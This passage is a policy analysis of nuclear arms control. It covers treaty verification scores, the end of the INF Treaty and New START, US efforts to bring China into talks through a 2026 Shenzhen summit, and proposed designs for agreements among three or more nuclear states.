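| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | More than fifty | Leading members inspect any station | 17.35 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that multilateral settings produce weaker verification even when the weapons are equally dangerous. They attribute the high scores of the American–Soviet treaties to symmetry, since both sides had the same incentive and ability to insist on inspections.

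The evidence for this is weaker than the precise scores suggest. Three of the top four agreements come from the same two powers, and each borrowed heavily from the one before, so they are closer to one success than to three. The highest-scoring agreement had five parties throughout its fifteen years in force. Wan and colleagues report that treaties on high-risk weapons score 13.97 points more on average than treaties on low-risk ones, but they give no average difference between bilateral and multilateral agreements.

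The ranking also depends on the weights. The published scores fit a total weight of 8.5, which would leave only 1.5 for independent inspectors and national technical means together. If the Iran deal gets full marks for independent inspectors and START I, whose parties inspected each other, gets none, adding 1 to that variable's weight raises the Iran deal to about 54 and lowers START I to about 53. A multilateral agreement then ranks first. Wan and colleagues give independence a low weight because they regard it as institutional architecture, which does not itself verify anything. A low weight seems reasonable for two superpowers with their own satellites and inspectors, but less so for a group of states that would have to rely on a shared inspectorate.

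The Antarctic Treaty's score raises a different doubt, because the score measures how much verification machinery an agreement has, not whether it is enough. The treaty's leading members may inspect any station on the continent at any time, and Russia and the United States carried out inspections together in 2012. Such inspections may be all the verification Antarctica needs.

The Iran deal is a weaker counterexample than its score implies, because only Iran was inspected. The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany agreed on what Iran should reveal and revealed nothing themselves. The deal did partly solve the problem of punishing one party without releasing the rest. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) describes its "snapback" clause, which let the other parties restore sanctions if Iran cheated, without anyone having to leave. The clause did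 not help when the United States left in 2018, while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying.

The Open Skies Treaty required members from NATO and the former Soviet bloc to accept a quota of flights by each other's unarmed aircraft, which photographed the territory below. Egel and Vaynman argue that these flights were critical in 2014, when Washington was responding to Russian activity in Ukraine, and that governments can share treaty information more easily than intelligence from their own spying. This was a benefit of having many countries watching. But the treaty did not limit weapons, so its members could be open with each other without giving anything up. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

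The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the strongest evidence against the claim, and Wan and colleagues do not report a score for it. The treaty has more than 190 members and bans an entire class of weapons. Its standing inspectorate watched members destroy every stockpile they declared, more than 70,000 tonnes in all, most of it Russian and American. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another's territory, though none ever has. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the United States rejected a plan for some checks in 2001. That treaty has almost as many members, so the number of parties cannot explain the difference in inspection between the two.

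Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, hid part of its programme from inspectors and used chemical weapons again. Egel and Vaynman point out that other members did not follow its example. Hardly any government thought its survival depended on chemical weapons, so it was much easier to let inspectors in. Egel and Vaynman expect multilateral agreements to work best in cases like this, where most states lose little by complying, and think two-party talks are better when the threat comes from one particular rival. On that view, the superpowers' treaties had stronger inspections because the stakes were higher and the weapons were concentrated in two countries. A third nuclear power might find equally strong inspections harder to arrange, even if it wanted them.

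Timing may matter as much as the number of parties. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements in the same centre's database by how states check compliance. They found 17 new agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START. Nearly 40 per cent of the 128 agreements had no oversight. The exact counts depend on some loose sorting. The verified category is supposed to require an independent inspecting body, but it includes the INF Treaty and START I, whose parties inspected each other. The drop after the 1990s is too large for loose sorting to explain.

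Wan, Tefera and colleagues think verification requires mutual trust at a moment when both sides feel vulnerable, but the vulnerability may matter more than the trust. In 2002, when relations between Washington and Moscow were unusually good, the two governments signed a two-page treaty that limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads but had no agreed definitions, counting rules or monitoring. The Bush administration saw little need for them because it no longer regarded Russia as an enemy.

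## The attempt to bring in China, 2018 to December 2026

On 3 December 2018 President Donald Trump tweeted that he, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin would some day talk about halting the arms race. Until then, according to Kühn and colleagues, no American president had officially proposed extending nuclear arms control beyond Washington and Moscow. Trump was preparing at the time to leave one of the two treaties that still limited American and Russian missiles.

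### The end of the INF Treaty

The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty, the 1987 ban on medium-range ground-launched missiles, on 2 August 2019. Since 2014, American officials had accused Russia of building a cruise missile with a banned range, which Russia denied. They also complained that the treaty left China free to build such missiles, which made up most of its missile force.

Accounts differ on which complaint mattered more. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, mentions only Russian violations in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). Luchina (2025), in *Russia and China in the Great Strategic Triangle*, thinks Washington probably left to counter China's missiles. Luchina is a Russian scholar and has an obvious reason to prefer that explanation, but Kühn and colleagues note that American officials also insisted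 China was a key reason for the decision.

The United States' next steps suggest that China mattered a good deal. The day after the treaty ended, the defence secretary, Mark Esper, said he wanted to put such missiles in Asia. The US Army took a launcher called Typhon to the Philippines in 2024 and to Japan for exercises in 2025. The treaty would have banned Typhon, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). In August 2025 Russia dropped its promise not to deploy missiles of this kind unless the United States did.

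Neither complaint was new in 2019, though. China had been building these missiles for two decades, and the United States had stayed in the INF Treaty for five years after first accusing Russia of cheating. Reagan had also kept the ABM Treaty while he pressed the Soviets to dismantle an illegal radar. The Russian violation gave Washington a case for withdrawal that its NATO allies would support, and China's missiles gave it a reason not to try very hard to save the INF Treaty. A president who valued the treaty more might have stayed in despite both.

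### Empty seats in Vienna

In 2019 Trump said that he and Putin had discussed a three-way deal and that China "would very much like" to join. Beijing denied it. In May three Republicans in Congress introduced a bill to block any extension of New START unless China became a party. That December the State Department invited Russia and China to separate talks. American and Russian officials met in January 2020, and China did not reply.

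New START was due to expire in February 2021. CISAC's *What comes after New START?* reports that Trump's negotiator, Marshall Billingslea, insisted in May 2020 that China take part. When he met Russian officials in Vienna that June, he set out Chinese flags in front of empty seats. China called this "unserious, unprofessional, and unappealing".

Billingslea also proposed that the United States and Russia freeze all their warheads for a year, including the stored and short-range ones that New START did not count. Russia accepted the freeze but rejected any system for checking it.

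Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, blames the failure partly on advisers who persuaded Trump to include China (*The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, 2026). He points out that Russia responded by demanding that Britain and France join too. Insisting on China probably did waste several months. But the proposed freeze involved only two countries, and they quarreled over verification, which had also held up American and Soviet negotiators in the 1960s.

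Joe Biden became president on 20 January 2021 and agreed with Putin two weeks later to extend New START for five years. They did not change its terms or ask China to join. That summer, researchers studying satellite images found that China was building three large fields of missile silos.

### Ukraine, Taiwan and two broken dialogues

The Biden administration held three meetings with Russia in 2021 and early 2022 on what might follow New START. It ended the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

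New START inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty on 21 February 2023. He accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases while the United States demanded to inspect Russian nuclear sites. Ukrainian drones had struck the bomber base at Engels two months earlier. Putin also said Russia would not return to the treaty until it knew how British and French weapons would count.

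The complaint about bomber bases was weak as a worry about secrets, because anyone with satellite pictures can find a bomber base, and an inspector counting warheads would learn little more that could help a drone pilot. It was stronger as a political argument, since few governments would welcome inspectors from a country that was arming their enemy.

American and Chinese officials met in Washington in November 2023 to discuss nuclear arms control. According to the Arms Control Association, China then declined to continue the talks, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan.

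### The last limits expire

On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's main limits for a year after it expired, but he did not offer to restore inspections or data exchanges. The proposal had to be informal, because the treaty allowed only one extension and Biden and Putin had already used it. Trump called it a "good idea", but Russia still had no formal reply on 4 February 2026, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The treaty expired the next day, and Trump called for a new and better one.

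Axios reported that American and Russian officials meeting in Abu Dhabi had discussed keeping to the limits informally for six months. Putin's spokesman confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Six days later Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, said he knew of no agreement to do so. Each country could therefore add warheads at any time without breaking a promise to the other.

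Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, thought the United States should accept Putin's offer. She told the Senate that Russia could quickly load extra warheads onto its missiles, and that this would be worse to face while also responding to China's build-up.

The government replied that a treaty with one rival was no longer suitable now that it faced two. Rubio, then secretary of state, made this case in *The Next Era of Nuclear Arms Control*, an essay published the day after the treaty expired, which calls the two-country model obsolete because of China's build-up. DiNanno made the same argument in Geneva that day. Yeaw used an imaginary grid to explain it in a public discussion, recorded in the Hudson Institute's *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw* (2026).

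| Covered by New START? | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads that can reach another continent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shorter-range warheads | No | No | No |

Yeaw pointed out that the treaty covered two of the six boxes, but the boxes hold very different numbers of warheads. A treaty between the United States and Russia on every type of warhead would cover 93 per cent of the three countries' usable warheads.

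Much of the American case against New START is about Russia and would apply even if China had no nuclear weapons. In 1991 and 1992 the American, Soviet and Russian presidents made informal promises to withdraw or destroy thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. DiNanno claims that the United States kept its promise while Russia modernised and expanded its short-range force. As a result, New START covered almost all deployed American weapons but only a fraction of Russia's. It also did not cover a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia had recently tested.

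DiNanno complains that China used the years of American and Russian restraint to expand its arsenal. The timing fits, but it is hard to see why larger American and Russian forces would have made China think it needed fewer weapons. Luchina and Kimball think China is building more because it fears that an American first strike could destroy its force. If they are right, an American build-up would probably encourage a Chinese one.

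The speed of China's build-up is also in dispute. The Tribune Chronicle (2026) reported that Yeaw told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that China might reach parity within four or five years. To match the usable American stockpile in five years, China would have to add more than 600 warheads a year, about twelve times its average rate since 2020 by SIPRI's estimates. Yeaw may have meant parity in launchers, where China is much closer. At the Hudson Institute he admitted that nobody knows what sort of parity China is aiming for.

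### What China wants

Chinese officials argue first that their arsenal is too small to limit. After New START expired, Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, said China would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage" because its forces were "not on the same scale" as those of the United States and Russia (Fortune, 2026). He also urged Washington to accept Putin's offer.

China also wants the two larger powers to cut first. Its November 2025 arms control white paper, quoted in Security Outlines' *Moralising Arms Control Vocabulary*, calls for "drastic and substantive reductions" by the countries with the largest arsenals. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, said that China would gladly join if the United States came down to its level. To match China's stockpile today, the United States would have to give up 83 per cent of its usable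 warheads.

China may privately be prepared to settle for less than it asks for in public. On the morning of the Shenzhen summit, Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had asked whether he would cut 2,000 weapons if they stopped building. A cut of that size would leave the United States with about 1,700 usable warheads, nearly three times as many as China. But this is only Trump's account, and he did not say who made the offer or when.

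The third reason is secrecy. If a surprise attack destroyed 95 per cent of each country's usable warheads, the United States would have 185 left and China 31. China therefore has more to lose if an attacker finds a few more of its missiles, and it has relied on keeping enemies unsure of how many missiles it has and where they are. Declarations and inspections of the kind New START required would take away some of this protection.

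*Back from the Brink?* (Peczeli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 article by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang, who writes that China has traditionally treated arms control mainly as a way for others to restrain it, and has put building up its forces ahead of reassuring its rivals. Wu thinks this tradition needs to change, and that China should see more value in reassurance as its arsenal grows.

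Yeaw asks whether China would have any incentive to accept limits once it had reached parity. The Soviet example suggests that it might, since Moscow agreed to freeze its launchers only after it had caught up. A larger Chinese force that could survive an attack would also depend less on secrecy. Waiting is dangerous because nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how large a force it intends to build. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) notes that the white paper gives only limited insight into the reasons for the build-up. In another article that Peczeli and colleagues summarise, Fiona Cunningham finds that what China is building differs from what its nuclear experts recommend.

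China has proposed that the five recognized nuclear-weapon states promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The proposal suits China, which already makes that promise and would not have to reveal or give up any weapons.

### What Russia and the United States want

Russia insists on counting British and French weapons. SIPRI estimates that Britain and France have a combined 515 usable warheads. Adding these to the American stockpile gives 4,215, close to Russia's 4,400. Russia also wants to discuss American missile defences and long-range conventional weapons. According to CISAC, Russia refuses to negotiate over its short-range nuclear weapons because it regards them as offsetting NATO's advantage in conventional forces.

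Russia has not pressed China to join, though in 2020 its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he would look with interest at a concrete American proposal for three-way talks. Russia had some reason to be interested, because China could hit the main cities in European Russia. But Luchina argues that Russia and China now trust each other enough not to need arms control between themselves, so neither has much interest in drawing the other into talks with Washington. Russia also depends heavily on Chinese support while it fights in Ukraine, so this is a bad time for it to ask China for a favour on America's behalf.

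The United States fears having to deter Russia and China at once. DiNanno and Rubio also accuse Russia of supporting China's build-up, and DiNanno says Russia is helping China produce the material for its warheads. If so, Russia is adding to the arsenal that Washington cites as its reason for refusing another treaty with Russia alone.

American officials have been less clear about which countries they want in the talks. In January 2026 Trump told the New York Times that he would like China in a new treaty but "would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese". On 4 February Rubio said real arms control was impossible without China. On 17 February, CISAC reports, Yeaw said that "all nuclear weapons states need to be involved". Kimball complained in February that there was no sign that the US government had proposed talks to China alone since Trump returned to office in 2025.

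American officials then met a Russian delegation in Geneva on 23 February and were due to meet a Chinese one the next day, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Delegation to Meet Chinese Counterparts in Geneva* (2026). A new dispute with China had begun on 6 February, when DiNanno accused it of secretly carrying out a small nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. China denied this. The organisation that monitors for nuclear tests had recorded two very small tremors twelve seconds apart on the day of the alleged explosion, but said it could not determine their cause from that data alone.

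American officials told the Wall Street Journal that by September the two governments were quietly discussing the alleged test and China's build-up. CNN reported in October that China had proposed that the two countries visit each other's weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that they had not made the offer, which would have been remarkable from such a secretive government. The same week, Yeaw gave a public presentation at the UN on Chinese and Russian testing, which several diplomats described as confrontational.

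### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

The three presidents met for about 80 minutes in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Their joint declaration included two sentences about nuclear weapons. In one they repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and in the other they promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

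They did not mention limits, reductions or negotiations. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, points out that the dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. When Reagan and Gorbachev met in 1987, by contrast, they welcomed an agreement to set up a nuclear risk reduction centre in each capital. The rest of the Shenzhen declaration covered matters such as reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court, and did not name the war in Ukraine. Putin told reporters that the declaration set no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that officials from the three countries would stay in contact at working level.

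In his own statement, Xi repeated that the world should eventually ban and destroy all nuclear weapons, but, as the Arms Control Association noticed, he did not repeat that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China would negotiate. The omission may signal that China has become more flexible, or Xi may simply have wanted to avoid an argument with his guests. It is weak evidence that China has dropped the condition, which it had restated in its white paper a year earlier and again in February. The evidence would be stronger if Chinese officials also left the condition out at the next working-level meeting.

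In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Kimball called the summit a missed opportunity. He pointed out that in January 2022 the same three countries, with Britain and France, had made the same statement about nuclear war and had gone further by also declaring their desire to work towards disarmament. The five already had a forum for discussing nuclear risks, the P5 process, which has produced no limits.

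He is right that the text is weaker than the one from 2022. The case for the meeting is that the leaders themselves attended, which has never happened in the P5 process. The day before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) argued that it would be significant if the leaders committed to a dialogue and gave clear directives to begin one. They made the commitment but published no directives.

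The first sign from Moscow came on 20 November, when Ryabkov said there were no grounds for saying that Russia would begin a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control, whether with the United States alone or with China as well, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). He said the summit might bring detailed discussion closer, but thought it rash to treat stability as a matter of nuclear weapons alone when countries were developing new kinds of weapon. In the December issue of the association's journal, Kimball wrote that there were still no negotiations in any format.

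### How much did a third country matter?

Talks between two governments mostly went no better than talks among three, which suggests that the number of parties was not the main obstacle.

| When | What failed | Governments involved | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | INF Treaty | United States, Russia | Russian violation; China's missiles |
| 2020 | Three-way talks and warhead freeze | United States, Russia; China refused to attend | China's smaller arsenal; verification |
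| February 2022 | Dialogue on what might follow New START | United States, Russia | Invasion of Ukraine |
| February 2023 | Russia's participation in New START | United States, Russia | War in Ukraine; British and French weapons |
| After November 2023 | Nuclear talks | United States, China | Arms for Taiwan |
| February 2026 | Putin's offer to keep the limits | United States, Russia | China's build-up; Russian weapons outside the treaty |

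The war in Ukraine best explains the failures of 2022 and 2023, but it did not make limits impossible, because Putin made his 2025 offer during the war. Nixon and Brezhnev also signed SALT I during the Vietnam War, in which they backed opposite sides. Less than three weeks earlier, Nixon had ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, which Soviet ships were using.

The dispute over Taiwan explains why China stopped talking after November 2023, but not why it refused to discuss limits in 2019 and 2020, when it cited the size of its arsenal. Disputes over Taiwan will probably keep interrupting talks. In February 2026 Beijing privately warned that a planned $20 billion arms sale to the island could derail Trump's visit to China, the Financial Times reported.

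Missile defence is a more lasting obstacle. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and CISAC notes that Russia or China could easily overwhelm them. That is true of an attack with all their missiles, but China must plan to retaliate with whatever survived an American first strike, which could be a few dozen warheads. Trump's planned Golden Dome would add interceptors in space and is supposed to stop even a Russian or Chinese attack. In 2019 the Pentagon ruled out any limits on defences against smaller powers such as North Korea. The threat from North Korea, which nobody was inviting to the talks, had therefore already made it harder for the United States to offer Russia and China the limits they wanted.

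Russian violations gave Washington good reason to distrust an offer that included no inspections. Still, accepting it would have carried little risk, since either side could have abandoned the limits at any time. The violations also had nothing to do with why China stayed away.

American politics mattered too. Biden extended New START within two weeks of taking office in 2021, after Trump had spent the last year of his first term trying to replace it. Biden's choice was easier than Trump's in 2026 because the Chinese silo fields were not yet public knowledge. A new treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, whose Democratic leader, Charles Schumer, called the Shenzhen summit "a historic embarrassment".

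China's refusal to accept limits seems to have more to do with unequal arsenals than with the number of countries involved. If Russia had no nuclear weapons, the United States would still have six times as many as China, and China would still have reason to resist inspections and a freeze. The Soviet Union resisted both in 1964, when it was the weaker of the two superpowers.

A third country makes this inequality much harder to remove through negotiation. China wants deep American cuts before it will negotiate. The United States will not cut far below Russia's level, so Russia would have to cut as well, and Russia wants British and French weapons counted first. If the talks involved only the United States and China, the United States could decide alone whether China's participation was worth the cuts, but the decision now also depends on Russia, Britain and France.

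## Designs for an agreement among three or more nuclear states

Since 2020, American, Russian and Chinese researchers have proposed several agreements that their three governments might all be able to sign. No three nuclear powers have tried any of these designs, and Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva (2025) call multilateral nuclear arms control "a completely novel case" in *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control*. The evidence for and against each design is therefore mostly arithmetic, plus how similar terms have fared in treaties between two powers.

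### A ceiling, a freeze and a cut

The table applies three simple formulas to the usable stockpiles that SIPRI estimated for January 2026. The ceiling of 2,000 and the cut of one-third are arbitrary, but other figures would not change which states do best.

| Formula | Russia | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable warheads now | 4,400 | 3,700 | 620 |
| Equal ceiling of 2,000 | 2,000 (cuts 2,400) | 2,000 (cuts 1,700) | Up to 2,000 (may add 1,380) |
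| Freeze | 4,400 | 3,700 | 620 |
| Cut of one-third | 2,933 (cuts 1,467) | 2,467 (cuts 1,233) | 413 (cuts 207) |

China would gain most from the equal ceiling. It would give up nothing and could more than triple its arsenal, though at its average pace since 2020 that would take nearly 28 years. The United States would lose the most relative strength. It now has 74 per cent as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and would have 50 per cent if China built up to the limit. Russia would make the largest cut and have as many warheads as the United States, but the United States, Britain and France together would have 2,515 to Russia's 2,000.

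A freeze would suit the United States and Russia. The United States would keep about six times as many warheads as China, Russia would keep about seven times as many, and neither would have to dismantle any. China would forgo the 380 or more warheads that the Pentagon expects it to add by 2030.

An equal percentage cut would leave China worst off, although it looks fairer because Russia and the United States would together give up thirteen times as many warheads as China. After the cut, a surprise attack that destroyed 95 per cent of China's weapons would leave it 21 for retaliation instead of 31, and missile defences might stop many of those. (The attacker's arsenal would also be smaller, so it might destroy less than 95 per cent, which would reduce China's disadvantage.) The United States would gain slightly. Its ratio of warheads to each rival's would stay the same, but the cut would not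 apply to British and French forces, which would lift the Western total just above Russia's.

These results depend on counting all usable warheads. A freeze on deployed warheads would be even harsher on China, limiting it to 34. The three countries have much closer numbers of launchers and regional missiles, so several of the designs count those.

### One ceiling, with each state choosing its own mix

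In the 2020 collection by Kühn and colleagues, David Santoro, Alexey Arbatov and Tong Zhao give American, Russian and Chinese views of a possible agreement. All three thought a deal would have to give China something as well as constrain it.

Arbatov, who took part in the START I negotiations, suggests a ceiling of 2,000 warheads for each country. It would cover long-range missiles, the weapons on heavy bombers, and land-based missiles with ranges above 500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. By his figures, China had about 150 long-range nuclear missiles and up to 2,000 shorter-range conventional ones, so it would have to scrap some regional missiles to add many more long-range ones. However, many of its regional missiles probably have ranges below 500 kilometres and would not count. A second limit, of 500 to 600 long-range missiles and bombers, would keep China from building up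 too fast. He thinks inspectors could use methods much like those of the INF Treaty and START I.

China might accept this ceiling in return for recognition as an equal. The United States would find it harder to accept, because nuclear and conventional warheads count the same. China could replace conventional warheads with nuclear ones until it had 2,000 nuclear warheads, or as many as its permitted missiles and bombers could carry. China would also object that the ceiling omits cruise missiles on ships and submarines. Arbatov puts the American number of these at about 5,400 and expects China to ask for limits on them. They are very hard to count, because the same launch tubes also hold air-defence and anti-submarine missiles.

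Zhao proposes an equal ceiling on regional missiles alone, which would balance Chinese ground-launched missiles against American air-launched ones. China had between 1,250 and 2,650 such ground-launched missiles, and the United States was on course for about 2,000 air-launched ones, so neither would have to cut much. Russia had far fewer and could add missiles under the ceiling, but Zhao doubts it could afford many more.

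He also suggests bringing missile defences under a common ceiling, with four interceptors counting as one offensive missile, because the United States seems to plan on firing four at each incoming intercontinental missile. America's 44 long-range interceptors would then count as 11 missiles. A future shield with 2,000 interceptors would count as 500, more than all the land-based intercontinental missiles the country has. Russia and China would like this design best, and it would be the hardest to get through the US Senate.

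Zhao leaves verification for later. His ceilings would begin as political promises, because China has little experience of inspections and none of the three countries trusts the others much. The lack of verification is a serious gap, since the low and high ends of his own estimate of China's regional missiles differ by 1,400 missiles.

### Counting launchers of every kind

Zhao noticed that the three countries had similar numbers of launchers if one added China's regional ballistic missiles to the long-range forces that New START covered. His count in 2020 was 668 for the United States, 662 for China and 513 for Russia. Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2021), in *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control*, turned the idea into a detailed treaty. It would set one equal limit on the total of:

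- launchers for ground-launched missiles with ranges above 475 kilometres;
- launchers for ballistic missiles on submarines;
- bombers with ranges above 2,000 kilometres.

Each launcher or bomber would count as one, whatever it carried. The 475-kilometre range threshold avoids the dispute over the Russian cruise missile that helped end the INF Treaty. Russia gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres, so its launchers would count without Russia having to admit that it had violated the treaty.

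In another, larger trade, the United States would count its land-based missile-defence launchers in Europe under the treaty, because Russia suspects they could fire cruise missiles. In return, Russia and China would agree to leave out American sea-based cruise missiles.

The parties could use satellites to count silos, submarines and bombers. But mobile launchers spend much of their time in garages, so each country would declare where it normally kept every one, update the list twice a year and accept inspections. Each of the three parties could inspect each of the others ten times a year, so each would host up to twenty inspections. These would be less intrusive than New START's because the inspectors would not look at warheads, but China would still have to reveal the home base of every mobile missile.

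By October 2021, Acton and colleagues counted about 1,000 launchers and bombers for China, 986 for the United States and more than 800 for Russia. They propose a limit slightly above the largest force, so that no country would have to dismantle anything. China would then have to choose between more long-range missiles, which worry the United States, and more regional ones, which worry American allies.

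The balance has probably shifted since 2021. The count then included about 100 Chinese launchers for intercontinental missiles, and Jeffrey Lewis now counts 550, assuming China fills them all. If nothing else changed, China's total would rise to about 1,450. The US total could also rise by a few hundred, because once the army had fired a missile far enough from one of its rocket launchers, every launcher of that type would count. The totals may therefore stay roughly equal, but at a higher level than in 2021.

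Like SALT I, the treaty would not limit the number of warheads on each missile. Acton and colleagues meant it to work alongside New START or a successor, which would have capped American and Russian warheads, but no such cap is now in force. Arbatov estimates that China could double or triple its warhead total just by replacing its single-warhead missiles with multiple-warhead ones.

### Unequal limits

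Santoro thinks equal limits would require either enormous American and Russian cuts or a huge Chinese build-up. He proposes instead that the United States and Russia cut their long-range forces to an agreed level and verify the cuts much as they did under START I. China would promise not to exceed that level and not to deploy its weapons. As the weaker power, it could reveal less than the other two.

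He insists that this would not give China permission to build up to the new level, but it's hard to see how it wouldn't. If the United States and Russia came down to 1,000 warheads and China promised not to exceed 1,000, China could legally add 380. The real inequality is in the rules on deployment and openness, which are the weakest part of the plan. Inspectors would see least of China, the country whose build-up most worries Washington. China has also begun to deploy a few warheads since 2020, so the plan would now require it to give up a practice it had not yet started then.

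A second treaty would reverse the roles. China would limit or cut its regional missiles, while the United States and Russia would promise not to exceed China's level and accept limits on their cruise missiles at sea. Santoro expects China to refuse this unless the agreement on long-range forces comes first or at the same time.

Unequal limits seem possible when the country with the lower limit has something else it values, as Japan did in 1922 and the United States did in 1972. Arbatov's objection that no party would accept legal inferiority is therefore too strong, though Japan's later demand for equality suggests that unequal limits may not last.

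Zhao's least ambitious proposal is an unequal freeze on regional missiles in Asia and the Pacific. In 2020 it would have preserved a large Chinese lead and kept new American missiles from being deployed near China. The US Army has since taken its Typhon launcher to the Philippines and Japan, so a freeze would now have to permit those launchers or require their withdrawal.

### Separate deals that depend on one another

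The United States could make different agreements with Russia and China instead of one treaty for all three countries. *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t* (Albertson, 2026) proposes a treaty with Russia based on inspections and data exchanges. It would either drop numerical limits or set them comfortably above New START's, so that the United States could respond to China. The two countries would tell each other the size of their whole arsenals, including short-range weapons, and inspectors would check the figures at warhead storage sites, which New START did not provide for.

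The treaty would last five years and could be extended once for five more. The United States could withdraw if China expanded its forces too much, and Russia could withdraw if American missile defences grew too much. Like the escape clause in the 1930 naval treaty, these provisions would make the treaty easier to sign, but a Chinese buildup could end it even though China would not be a party.

Russia's willingness is also doubtful, since Putin offered limits without inspections and Albertson wants inspections without limits.

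Acton and colleagues suggest that arms control with China start with the material used in warheads. The United States and China would stop making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons and place any new civilian production under international inspection. They would also tell each other in confidence how much they already had, though nobody could fully verify these stocks. China would reveal a rough upper limit on its arsenal but no locations. Satellites could monitor plutonium plants, and inspectors could wipe surfaces inside enrichment plants to look for traces of weapons-grade uranium.

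The United States stopped production decades ago and has more material than it needs, so it would have to offer China something else. Acton and colleagues suggest a promise not to test or deploy missile defences in space. In 2021 they thought such defences were unlikely ever to work well enough to matter, so the United States would have given up little by making the promise. Trump now plans space-based interceptors for Golden Dome, so the same promise would be a major concession.

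The benefit to Washington may have shrunk as well. The proposal relied on an American intelligence estimate that China had enough material for perhaps twice as many warheads as it had at the time. The Pentagon's count of Chinese warheads has roughly tripled since 2020, so either the estimate was too low or China has made more material.

Acton and colleagues would then make both the US–China halt in production and a US–Russian limit on Russia's newest long-range weapons depend on a three-way ban on missile defences in space. Washington would discuss different issues with each rival, so nobody would have to agree on how many warheads China should have compared with Russia. But if one state broke a commitment, all the agreements could collapse. Zhao also warns that China dislikes bilateral talks, which would cast it as the new Soviet Union, and might feel safer in a three-way negotiation where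 Russia could support it on missile defence.

### Warnings, rules and information

Acton and colleagues propose a single agreement under which the United States, Russia and China would warn each other before missile tests, space launches and missile-defence tests. A launch can be mistaken for an attack, as in January 1995, when Russia took a research rocket launched off the Norwegian coast for an American missile. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin within four minutes, and he activated the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike. The United States and Russia have agreed to warn each other before missile tests, and so have Russia and China, but the United States and China have not. Messmer (2026), in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, recommends building on the agreement between China and Russia.

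These measures are easier to accept because a warning is equally useful whether the sender has 600 warheads or 4,000. Each state can verify compliance with most of the measures using its own satellites and radars. Acton and colleagues also propose that the three countries keep their satellites a minimum distance from one another's early-warning and military communications satellites, so that a routine manoeuvre is not mistaken for the start of an attack.

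Other rules would be harder to verify. *Three arms control proposals for a post-New START world* (Rodgers and Horschig, 2026) proposes a ban on letting artificial intelligence decide to launch nuclear weapons. China, the United States, Britain and France have all endorsed human control over that decision, but Russia objects that nobody could verify a ban. The paper also proposes that the P5 agree on what counts as a nuclear test, which the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty does not define. A shared definition might have narrowed this year's dispute over the alleged Chinese test, although it could not have settled what happened.

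Woolf (2026), in *Four options for arms control after New START*, weighs four courses for Washington:

1. It could resume talks with Russia, but a promise to keep the old limits without monitoring might slow its response to China.
2. It could try to include China, which has repeatedly refused.
3. It could build up first, which some experts expect to provide bargaining power and others expect to speed up the race.
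4. It could talk to both rivals without seeking a treaty.

She prefers the fourth, in which the leaders would agree on broad principles while expert groups worked out practical measures, such as better communication links. She concedes that this would do little in the near term about Russian and Chinese build-ups. The Shenzhen declaration provided the broad principles nine months later, but the three governments have not announced any expert groups.

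Nelson and O'Hanlon, writing for Brookings, propose greater openness but no stricter limits. Governments would exchange data on their weapons and defences, declare what they planned to build, and endorse non-binding benchmarks that discouraged large increases. Monitoring would check whether a country's behaviour fitted its declared plans, without trying to verify exact numbers. The aim is to limit uncertainty. If China declared that it would stop at 1,000 warheads and its construction sites were consistent with that, American planners would have less reason to prepare for 2,000.

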